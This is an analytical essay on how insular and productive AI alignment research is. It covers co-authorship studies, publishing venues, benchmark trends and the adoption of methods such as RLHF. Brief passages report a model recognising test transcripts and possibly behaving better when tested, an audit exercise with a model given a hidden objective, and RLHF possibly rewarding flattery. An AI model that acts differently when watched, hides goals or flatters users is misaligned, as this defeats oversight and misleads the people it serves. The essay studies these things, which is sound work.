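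Small early samples can also make a research agenda's decline look larger than it was. *Whose Safety?* (2026) reports that agent foundations fell from 17.6% of safety papers in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025. Some years in that analysis have fewer than 50 papers, and the 2020 percentages match a total of 34, six of them on agent foundations. If there were 1,000 safety papers in 2025, 0.6% would also be six, so the agenda may have stayed the same size while the rest of the field grew.

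### Co-authors in AI safety and AI ethics

The best-known figure on insularity in this area comes from *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025). The paper compared AI safety with AI ethics, which focuses on present harms such as bias and surveillance, and found that 83.1% of co-author links were between researchers in the same field.

A study of co-authorship in AI safety and ethics research started with 102,329 papers published at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. It kept papers that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to remove irrelevant ones, which left 6,442. It linked authors who had written together and dropped anyone with only one paper, leaving 4,564 people.

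The study's coauthorship data do not measure how insular alignment research is within machine learning. Safety researchers may cite work on fairness without writing with the people who did it. The study also leaves out most of the people they might collaborate with. If a safety researcher writes mainly with roboticists, their joint papers on robotics aren't in the collection, so those links don't count as openness. The collection also omits forum posts and preprints. Roytburg and Miller excluded preprints because they haven't been reviewed and many would duplicate conference papers.

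The 83.1% also depends on how the study labels people. It labels papers by keyword and authors by their papers, so two people who wrote all their papers together automatically share a label. Roytburg and Miller tested their result by shuffling labels among authors, which doesn't correct for this. A better test would shuffle labels among papers and then relabel the authors.

Among authors with at least two papers, 51% had matched both sets of keywords. Yet the published percentages leave no room for a mixed category. In the study, 73.5% of safety researchers' links go to other safety researchers, and 68.2% of ethics researchers' links go to other ethics researchers. For each link between the fields, there are then 0.735/0.265 ≈ 2.77 links within safety and 0.682/0.318 ≈ 2.14 within ethics. The share within a field is

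(2.77 + 2.14) / (2.77 + 2.14 + 1) ≈ 0.831

which is the published total. Every link in the calculation must therefore join people labelled as either safety or ethics, and the result could change a lot with a different rule for people who work on both.

According to the paper's abstract, 5% of papers carry more than 85% of the connections between the fields. In the detailed results, the 5% of authors with the most co-authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest paths between the fields, compared with 86.4% when the labels are randomly shuffled. Nearly all of this concentration exists because a few people have many co-authors, as in most research networks, and very little of it reflects a gap between safety and ethics.

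Another of the study's measures hardly supports the idea that safety and ethics researchers form two closed groups. A chain of at most five co-author links connects 23.6% of pairs of safety researchers, 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers, and 16.9% of pairs with one researcher from each field. By this measure, ethics researchers are slightly closer to safety researchers than to one another.

*What holds AI safety together?* mapped a network of co-authors from 200 papers that safety researchers regard as essential. It found that researchers were only slightly more likely than chance to collaborate within the same type of institution. The score was 0.087, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 means that people never collaborate across types. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind were more insular than universities and non-profit organisations. The compilers chose the papers by hand, so the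 network can't show how isolated lesser-known researchers are.

### A critique of the community's culture

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) ask how the community maintains itself, which paper counts cannot show. They argue that people interested in effective altruism, existential risk and the long-term future have merged into one community with its own values and ways of producing knowledge. They examine online forums, career advice, AI forecasting, safety research and prize competitions, and conclude that community-building and research reinforce each other.

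These activities closely match the inflows that sustain any research community. Career advice brings in people, prizes bring money and credit, and forums provide outlets. Ahmed and colleagues also note that the community remained strong after the FTX Future Fund dissolved. Their account is good evidence that AI safety is self-sustaining, but much weaker evidence about whether it is productive, because productive fields also advise students and award prizes.

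Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that some researchers in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language, say newcomers to mechanistic interpretability ignore mainstream academic venues and therefore "reinvent" existing methods. An observer could test this by asking experts to look for earlier equivalents of the work in a random sample of interpretability papers, then checking whether the papers cite them. Transformer is not a hostile outsider, since its main funder is Coefficient Giving.

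Alignment researchers usually defend avoiding conferences by saying that they are too slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is a very long time at the frontier of AI. That delay is a good reason to publish a result online before a conference accepts it, but it doesn't explain a failure to cite papers that have been public for years. The AI researcher David Krueger collected other reasons for avoiding conferences from safety researchers outside academia. Some said they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, which suggests that they are insular.

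In another response, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn against the oversimplified idea that safety researchers are all committed to the same philosophy of the long-term future. On LessWrong, a forum popular with alignment researchers, the few comments on Ahmed and colleagues' paper were mostly about its readability.

Safety papers at three leading machine learning conferences increased from 9 in 2019 (0.3% of accepted papers) to 744 in 2025 (6.1%). Given this growth, it seems unlikely that the field is withdrawing from outside scrutiny, although some research agendas may have remained outside mainstream venues.

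### Calculating insularity for one agenda

An observer could measure the citation insularity of a single agenda as follows:

1. Write down what the agenda includes, and list its known papers. The 2025 review of about 70 agendas is a good starting point. According to its *Methodology* page, the reviewers collected about 3,300 candidate links, and they also list agendas known to be inactive.
2. Search for missing work by keyword, by author and with a classifier. Two people should decide independently whether each item belongs.
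3. Look up the papers in OpenAlex or Semantic Scholar, two free databases of publications and citations. Treat the forum, preprint and conference versions of a paper as one work.
4. Collect the links in forum posts and laboratory web pages, and the web addresses in papers' reference lists.
5. For each year, calculate what share of citations to the agenda's work come from members, and what share of members' own citations go to members.
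6. Choose a larger pool, such as all machine learning papers, and divide both shares by the agenda's share of the pool.
7. Do the same for about 50 other topics of similar size and age, and see where the agenda ranks.

The comparison with topics of the same size and age matters most. Suppose an agenda contains 1% of the pool's papers and gets 45% of its citations from its own members. If everyone cited at random, members would supply 1%, so the agenda's share is 45 times the expected share. If the comparison topics get 40% of their citations from their own members, or 40 times the expected share, the agenda is only one eighth more insular than normal. On the scale where 0 means random citation and 1 means complete closure, the agenda scores 0.44 and the comparison topics score 0.39.

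Researchers on any small topic mostly cite work on that topic, so a multiple of 40 can be normal. The highest possible multiple also falls as a topic grows, from 100 for a topic with 1% of the papers to 2 for one with half of them, so comparing the multiples of a small agenda and a large field is meaningless.

Even the remaining difference between 45 and 40 may not mean much. If the agenda has received only 200 citations, the margin of error on its 45% is about 7 percentage points either way. And if the comparison topics range from 25 to 60 times the expected share, an agenda at 45 times is unremarkable.

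Including forum data can change the result more than any of this. Suppose the 45% comes from 2,000 citations in papers, 900 of them by members. Adding 1,500 links from forum posts, 1,400 of them by members, raises the members' share to 2,300 of 3,500, or 66%, even though the agenda hasn't become more closed. Most of the comparison topics have no similar forum to include, so the fairest approach is to compare topics using papers alone and report the figure with forum posts separately. If an agenda's members publish mostly on forums, though, its papers may be too few or too unusual to represent it.

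Young agendas are also hard to assess because citations take years to accumulate. HKU's *Visibility Is Not Disruption*, a study of 399,881 AI-related articles and preprints, used a copy of OpenAlex from May 2026. Even among papers from 2021, only some had a full five years of citations by then. Most work on AI control is much newer, so an observer would have to count citations over one or two years and compare the counts with those for equally new topics. The diffusion index has the same limitation because it needs enough citations to average.

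AI-written papers can also distort citation counts, making an agenda look more insular even if no researcher changes their opinion. Suppose a group writes 30 papers a year, each citing 20 papers by members, while outsiders cite the group 400 times. Members supply 600 of the 1,000 citations, or 60%. If the group uses AI to write four times as many papers and outsiders still cite it 400 times, members supply 2,400 of 2,800, or 86%. Counting the separate teams that cite the agenda, instead of the papers, would remove most of this effect. Comparing topics within the same year would help only if researchers in every topic had adopted AI to a similar extent.

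### Where alignment researchers publish

A related measure is venue dependence, the share of a community's work that appears only in dedicated venues:

venue dependence = works found only in dedicated venues / all works

Suppose an agenda has 100 works. Fifty appear only on alignment forums and laboratory websites, 20 appear there and on arXiv, and 30 appear at general machine learning conferences. The agenda's venue dependence is 50% if arXiv counts as an outside venue and 70% if only peer-reviewed outlets count. An observer should report both figures, because arXiv doesn't review papers the way a journal does, so posting there is little evidence that an outsider has checked the work.

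For 2022, roughly 67% to 75% of the works in Kirchner and colleagues' collection appeared only on the forum. The lower figure (1,431 of 2,138) applies if all 707 arXiv papers had a matching forum post, and the higher figure (2,138 of 2,845) applies if none did. Both figures count a short post as equal to a long paper, so they overstate how much of the field's serious research was on the forum.

According to *AI Alignment Forum*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's encyclopaedia, the site opened in a trial version in July 2018 and officially in October. It replaced an earlier forum for agent foundations. Pablo (2022) quotes the founders' explanation that two decades earlier they might have created a conference or journal, but an online forum promised faster and more comprehensive peer review. Transformer reports that applicants must earn "significant trust" from existing members, for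 example by posting good work on LessWrong, and that a job in alignment is not enough. Insiders therefore control the forum, although anyone can read it.

The founders chose this arrangement, and Krueger's respondents said they didn't try to publish elsewhere. Supporters of cold fusion, by contrast, could blame hostile journals for their isolation. An observer therefore can't assume that alignment researchers use their own venues because outsiders have rejected their work. Theoretical work may be an exception, because it often doesn't suit conferences that reward better performance on standard tests.

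Workshops are the main alternative for unfinished or unusual work. Some take place at large machine learning conferences, where outsiders can attend. Others are separate meetings within the alignment community, such as ILIAD, a conference series on the mathematics of alignment whose 2025 meeting published reviewed proceedings. A workshop at a general conference is much weaker evidence of isolation than a separate meeting, so an observer should count them separately.

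Laboratory websites are a different kind of dedicated venue. Papers appear there quickly and reach many readers, but the company decides what is published. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that most feedback from outside the research team concerned how a paper would look, not whether it was right, and that researchers avoid projects they might not be allowed to publish. This selective publication does not show up in measures of citation insularity or venue dependence.

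### A new journal for alignment

In 2026 researchers founded the Alignment Journal, the field's first attempt at a dedicated academic journal with broad support. It began with invited papers and planned to open submissions to everyone in October.

The founders of the Alignment Journal argued that no existing outlet suits the field. In their view, traditional journals are slow, and their editors often don't know the alignment literature. Machine learning conferences give too much weight to short-term capabilities. Workshops filter papers poorly and don't provide formal publications that help a career. Forums are fast, but experts review few posts in depth. The founders also want to show outsiders, including funders and researchers in neighbouring fields, which results are the best.

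The journal concentrates on theory. Its editors want claims that would still matter without any particular model, dataset or benchmark, and they expect to reject most papers that only introduce a benchmark or report an evaluation. They ask for negative results, such as refutations of published work and failed attempts at formalisation. Authors must post a preprint on arXiv or a similar public archive.

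Several of its plans would bring in outside criticism. The founders intend to recruit reviewers from neighbouring disciplines and pay them roughly $500 to $2,000 per paper. For each accepted paper, a reviewer will also write a public summary that includes its weaknesses. In one such summary, from a trial at the ILIAD conference, the reviewer warned that the theorems in a paper on decision theory rely on strong assumptions and that their proofs may disappoint readers who expect new mathematics. Forum posts rarely come with such an assessment from someone who has checked the details.

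Other features give insiders more control. Two of the senior editors, Vanessa Kosoy and Daniel Murfet, lead research agendas of the kind the journal will review, and the founders' early plans left the conflict-of-interest policy undecided. The journal considers a paper valuable if it is the most valuable thing for at least some alignment researchers to read now, so a paper can meet this standard without interesting anyone else. Authors who object to a reviewer's summary can withdraw the paper, which also keeps the criticism from being published.

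The journal should raise or lower concern depending on where its papers would otherwise have gone. More experts will check theory that would have remained on a forum. Papers that general conferences would have accepted will lose some exposure to outsiders, since authors can't publish the same paper in both places.

Venue dependence, the share of work published in a community's own venues, doesn't distinguish well between these outcomes. Suppose an agenda has 60 works on the community's forums and 40 at general conferences, and preprints don't count as an outside venue. If 20 of the forum works become papers in the community's own journal, venue dependence stays at 60% although the work has had better scrutiny. If ten of the conference papers go to that journal instead, venue dependence rises to 70%, even if the journal's reviewers are stricter than the conference's.

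The journal is probably an improvement for agent foundations, because much of this work has appeared on forums and little at conferences. The journal matters much less for RLHF and adversarial robustness, since conferences already publish plenty of that research and the journal's editors would reject most of it. The founders plan to name the reviewers of accepted papers by default, so within a year or two anyone could count how many had never worked on alignment before. After that, it would be more useful to count how many refutations the journal has printed and how often people in decision theory, statistics and economics cite it.

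## Measured effects and practical use in alignment research

Citation and venue records show who reads alignment research, but not whether it is correct. Effect sizes that shrink over time would be better evidence that findings are wrong. However, measuring such a trend requires repeating the same outcome measure over several years under comparable conditions, and alignment research rarely meets all of these requirements.

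### Changing models, benchmarks and baselines

Alignment researchers usually test a new method on recent models, with a recent benchmark (a standard set of test tasks), against baselines that other people have improved since earlier studies. For example, teams that use RLHF often report what share of the time people prefer the new model's answers to its predecessor's, and the predecessor is different every time. Psychologists, by contrast, can give patients in 2025 the same depression questionnaire that other patients answered in 1995.

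A better baseline can look like a decline effect. The measured advantage of a method is

advantage = method's score − baseline's score

Suppose a method scores 60 when the baseline scores 50, and three years later it scores 70 when the baseline scores 68. Its advantage has fallen from 10 points to 2, even though the method has improved. Similarly, parenting programmes look less effective when researchers compare them with other help instead of a waiting list.

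Small changes to a test can affect results more than several years of research. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov et al., 2026) describes an experiment in which a small language model classified film reviews as positive or negative. The researchers' method improved the model's score by 37.2 points with one wording of the prompt and by 3.0 points with another.

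One remedy would be to rerun each year's methods on the same old open model and benchmark. This would give a clean trend, but the trend might no longer matter for the models people use.

### A pilot study of independent verification

Establishing a trend also requires someone to repeat the work. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) looked for independent checks in a pilot sample of ten alignment papers. Four were about RLHF, three about safety evaluation, two about mechanistic interpretability and one about robustness. None of the ten cited an independent replication, a third-party audit or an external attempt to break its central claim.

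With so few papers, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0 to 27.8%. When a sample of n papers contains no positive cases, the upper limit by Navaie's method is

1.96² / (n + 1.96²) = 3.84 / 13.84 ≈ 27.8%

The full study will cover at least 30 papers. If it also found none, the limit would fall to about 11%. Navaie coded the pilot papers alone, so nobody knows whether a second reader would have agreed. The full study will use two coders.

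The result is also weaker evidence of a problem than it seems. A new paper can seldom cite a replication of its own central claim, because nobody has had time to do one, and the pilot did not compare alignment papers with papers from other fields. Searching for later work that repeated the experiments in alignment papers from 2022 would be more informative. Two of the four running examples do have such checks, but they appear in other people's papers and on a public leaderboard.

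### Adversarial robustness on a public leaderboard

Adversarial robustness is the research agenda with the best series of measurements. The standard test uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as cats and lorries. An attacker may change the brightness of every pixel by up to 8 steps out of 255, which people hardly notice. Robust accuracy is the share of photographs that a model still classifies correctly after the attack. An ordinary model gets about 95% of the unaltered photographs right and 0% of the attacked ones.

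Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) set up *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard, because researchers could not tell which defences were making progress. They test every model with AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks, some of which use the model's internal workings. They also invite outsiders to design attacks against particular defences, and the leaderboard shows the lowest accuracy any known attack has produced. The RobustBench figures below are grouped by the year each method appeared.

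| Year | Best new model | Best new model of one fixed design (WideResNet-28-10) |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 44.04% | none |
| 2019 | 59.53% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | 65.87% | 62.76% |
| 2021 | 66.56% | 63.38% |
| 2022 | 65.79% | 61.04% |
| 2023 | 71.07% | 67.31% |
| 2024 | 73.71% | 67.73% |

The record rose by 21.8 points in the first two years and by 7.8 in the next four. The dip in 2022 means only that nobody beat the previous year's record. The outcome measure stayed the same throughout, but some of the progress came from larger networks. Between 2019 and 2024 the record rose by 14.2 points, but by only 8.2 among models of the same design. Training data changed too, and the 2024 record holder was trained on 300 million synthetic images.

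A decline effect would appear here as a gap between what a defence's inventors reported and what later attackers found. Croce and colleagues note that AutoAttack was a tougher test than the original evaluation for almost every defence. Of the 98 defended models on the list, five keep less than 10% accuracy under the best known attack, and all five date from 2019 or 2020. Every model from 2021 onwards keeps at least 40%. Researchers may have become more careful, or they may submit only models they expect to withstand attack.

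Researchers keep checking results after publication. A 2024 model scored 75.28% against AutoAttack, which would have put it in first place, but a more specialised attack reduced its score to 73.10%. Rousseau says pathological researchers avoid this kind of decisive experiment.

A reliable benchmark can still measure the wrong thing. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that the image changes the benchmark permits are unrealistically large, because even simple programs can detect nearly all the altered images. It also found that AutoAttack becomes less effective as image resolution increases. The leaderboard shows that robustness researchers have made real, checkable progress on their chosen problem, but it doesn't establish whether that progress protects systems in use.

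The newest entries on the list are from 2024. On RobustBench's harder version, which has 100 classes, a 2023 model leads at 42.66%. These results alone cannot show whether progress stalled or researchers moved on to other problems, such as attacks on language models.

### Sparse autoencoders and simple baselines

Interpretability has no comparable series, but researchers have tested one of its main methods many times. A language model's activity at one layer is a list of numbers, 2,304 of them in a small Google model called Gemma-2-2B. Each number tends to respond to several unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder converts the list into a much longer one, for example with 73,728 entries, of which only a few hundred at most are active at a time. It then tries to rebuild the original list. A common version learns by minimising

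reconstruction error + λ × total activity of the entries

where a larger λ makes more entries zero. Researchers hope that each entry, or feature, will correspond to one concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. If so, they could use it to detect the concept or to steer the model by strengthening it.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared sparse autoencoders with other methods on 500 concepts. One simple baseline, difference-in-means, averages the model's activity over texts that contain a concept, then subtracts the average over texts that do not. Another is a prompt asking the model to include the concept. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used a different baseline, autoencoders with some parts fixed at random values or kept close to them. Lamsiyah and colleagues, who reviewed 138 studies, also report a test of making a model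 answer in a chosen language.

| Test | Sparse autoencoder | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Steering, 0 to 2 (Wu and colleagues) | 0.165 | 0.239 (difference-in-means), 0.894 (prompting) |
| Detecting concepts, where 0.5 is chance (Wu and colleagues) | 0.695 | 0.942 (difference-in-means) |
| Interpretability of features (Korznikov and colleagues) | 0.90 | 0.87 (partly random) |
| Detection from a few features (Korznikov and colleagues) | 0.72 | 0.69 (partly random) |
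| Editing what a model does (Korznikov and colleagues) | 0.72 | 0.73 (partly random) |
| Choosing the output language (Lamsiyah and colleagues) | 42.3 | 84.5 (difference-in-means) |

Sparse autoencoders achieved 69% of the difference-in-means score for steering in 2025 and 50% in the later language test, but the tests used different models, tasks and scoring systems, so the lower figure in this table doesn't establish a decline. Changing the model alone can have a large effect. In Wu and colleagues' steering test, the gap between prompting and sparse autoencoders grew from 0.55 on the smaller model to 0.91 on the larger one. The larger model responded better to prompts, which raised the prompting score from 0.71 to 1.07, while the sparse autoencoder score barely changed, from about 0.16 to 0.17.

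The partly random baselines work like a placebo, so the relevant effect is the difference of 0.03 in interpretability rather than the full score of 0.90. Korznikov and colleagues also tested four types of autoencoder on artificial data with known features. In the more realistic version of the data, three of the four types found only 7–9% of the features, although they reproduced 71% of the variation. The placebo comparison is weaker for one baseline, because each feature's direction could move up to about 37 degrees from its random starting point, which leaves considerable room for learning.

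*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested whether sparse autoencoders add anything to a practitioner's existing tools. For each of 113 classification tasks, a selection procedure chose the most promising method, once with sparse autoencoders among the options and once without. When they were included, the procedure chose them for 14 tasks, but average performance fell slightly. They also did not help consistently when data were scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers called these results "substantially more negative" than those they had posted a few months earlier, a small decline effect within one team.

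Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that sparse autoencoders were worse than linear probes at detecting harmful intent in unfamiliar kinds of prompts. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on labelled examples of a model's activity. The team then gave fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

Supporters reply that the critics chose the wrong features. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) reports that selecting features by their influence on the model's output, instead of by the texts that activate them, closes most of the gap in steering. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) labelled features with tags from questions on the website Stack Exchange. Their steering came close to the reference score for LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning, but remained below prompting. However, their test was not quite the same, and prompting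 also scored better with the new labels, perhaps because the concepts were simpler.

On present evidence, sparse autoencoders are a poor choice when someone already knows what to look for and has labelled examples. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend starting with a probe in that case. They consider sparse autoencoders more promising for exploring a model without a fixed target, where results are harder to score.

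The community's response to the bad news is more encouraging than the results. Several of the critics, including Neel Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan, had helped build the sparse autoencoders that others were using. They ran the unfavourable comparisons, published them and changed their plans. Research on the method continued, as it did on candidate genes, but much of the later work tests the objections instead of ignoring them.

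### Agent foundations without effect sizes

Most work on agent foundations consists of definitions, theorems and arguments. A theorem has no effect size, and repeating a correct proof gives the same result. A steady record of correct theorems is therefore no evidence against a decline, and little evidence that the theorems help anyone build a safer system.

An observer could measure progress against a dated list of open problems. Suppose researchers publish 20 problems in 2026 and state what would count as solving each one. By 2031 they have solved five, proved three impossible, replaced four with different problems and left eight open. An impossibility proof also settles a question, so eight of the 20, or 40%, have been answered. The replaced problems should stay in the total, because otherwise the community could improve its score by dropping hard problems.

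Researchers could still choose easy problems, so outsiders should help select the problems. Recording how the assumptions change would also help. A theorem about an agent with unlimited computing power becomes more useful if a later version covers an agent with a realistic amount. If the same unrealistic assumptions remain after ten years of work, that is a bad sign, even if every proof is correct.

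Agent foundations makes few testable predictions, so observers would learn little yet from scoring the field on its surprising ones. For now, it is easier to judge whether the mathematics is advancing than whether it is relevant to alignment.

### Use beyond citations

A citation does not show whether a result changed what its reader did. *From Insights to Actions* (Mosbach and colleagues, 2024) studied the influence of interpretability research by analysing citations and surveying language-processing researchers. These researchers often cited interpretability work and considered it important, but many influential papers outside interpretability mentioned its findings without depending on them. The analysis centres on conference papers from 2018 to 2023, so it predates most research on sparse autoencoders.

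More recent examples come from outside computer science. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) applied sparse autoencoders to a model trained on data about neutrinos, particles that rarely interact with matter. The method separated two properties of the data that a standard statistical technique had combined. But no single autoencoder feature passed the researchers' tests for predicting errors in a neutrino's estimated direction, while a linear probe predicted them with a score of 0.925, where 0.5 is chance. This is use outside the field, with mixed results similar to those for language models.

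Outside of other research, people can adopt alignment work in four main places: AI training, developers' pre-release audits, commercial products, and standards or laws. The public record of adoption is incomplete in all four. For example, investors have put about $218 million into four companies that sell security for AI systems, but investment reflects expected use. Paying customers, or a product that relies on a particular published method, would be better evidence of actual use.

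Standards have a similar weakness. The EU's AI Act mentions adversarial examples among the attacks that providers of high-risk systems must guard against where appropriate. Lawmakers have taken a concept from the agenda, but a company can comply with the Act without using any defence from the leaderboard. Navaie observes that existing governance regimes emphasise organisational processes over worst-case testing in individual experiments.

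### Interpretability in pre-release audits

Developers now use interpretability to audit models before release. In May 2026, Anthropic published natural language autoencoders, which turn a model's internal activity into readable text. In the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, this method indicated that the model recognised it was being tested in 16–26% of benchmark transcripts, compared with less than 1% of transcripts from real use.

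Such a finding matters because a model that recognises a test may behave better during it, and its written answers may not reveal this. The finding also concerns a system that people use, which brings it closer to the purpose of alignment research than a score on an academic benchmark.

Anthropic developed the method and audited its own model, so this is evidence of adoption within only one company. Use by a competitor or a government institute would be stronger evidence. It is also unclear how much the method adds to simpler ones. In an earlier exercise, published in 2025, Anthropic researchers gave a model a hidden objective and asked teams to discover it. Sparse autoencoders helped, but searching text by meaning was also a good baseline.

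An observer could ask developers to record, for each audit, what interpretability revealed, whether a method that needs fewer resources had already revealed it, and whether the finding changed the model or its release. A few years of these records would form the series of comparable measurements that interpretability lacks.

### How success removed RLHF from the count

RLHF has the clearest outside use of the four agendas, and it shows how a count of safety research can mislead. Alignment researchers did much of the early work, including a 2017 paper on learning from human preferences. Between 2021 and 2025, the number of papers on RLHF and related methods rose about seventyfold, from 25 to 1,777, while the number on AI safety as a whole rose about elevenfold.

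By then, companies routinely used these methods to train commercial language models, and many people no longer regarded them as safety research. An observer who listed only the agendas still labeled alignment would omit the one that outsiders had adopted most widely.

The remaining agendas look worse as a group when successful ones become part of ordinary engineering and are no longer counted. Suppose ten agendas exist in 2016, and four eventually produce widely used methods. If three of those four leave the list, an observer in 2026 finds one success among seven agendas, a rate of 14% rather than 40%. Something similar happened to invariant theory when other branches of mathematics absorbed its useful parts.

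Fixing the list of agendas at an early date, like fixing the membership of a community, avoids this error but makes it tempting to make the opposite one, crediting the alignment community with everything that engineers built afterwards. A fair count would credit it with the early methods and later work that clearly depends on them, but not with all 1,777 papers.

### Commercial value and safety

A critic could object that RLHF's adoption shows only that it is profitable. Companies want models that follow instructions and give answers people like, and they would pay for that even if it did nothing for safety. People may also prefer flattering answers to accurate ones, in which case companies may adopt RLHF partly because flattery sells.

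The objection is right about safety, but adoption is good evidence that a method works. A company that trains a model with a useless technique wastes money and soon finds out that the technique doesn't work. The careless laboratories in Smaldino and McElreath's model had no such users, which is partly why their false results could spread. RLHF is therefore productive in the sense that outsiders can use its results, whether or not it has made AI systems safer.

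When a company adopts a technique despite a drawback, such as an audit that delays a release or a safeguard that slows a product, this is stronger evidence about safety than the adoption of a technique that also increases sales. The company may still be protecting its reputation, so someone has to measure whether dangerous behaviour becomes less common.

Commercial value also distorts comparisons between agendas. Companies had a commercial reason to use RLHF as soon as it improved chatbots, whereas agent foundations research produces nothing they can sell and may concern systems that do not exist yet. A lack of adoption is therefore weaker evidence against agent foundations than against a method that developers could easily use today but have chosen not to.
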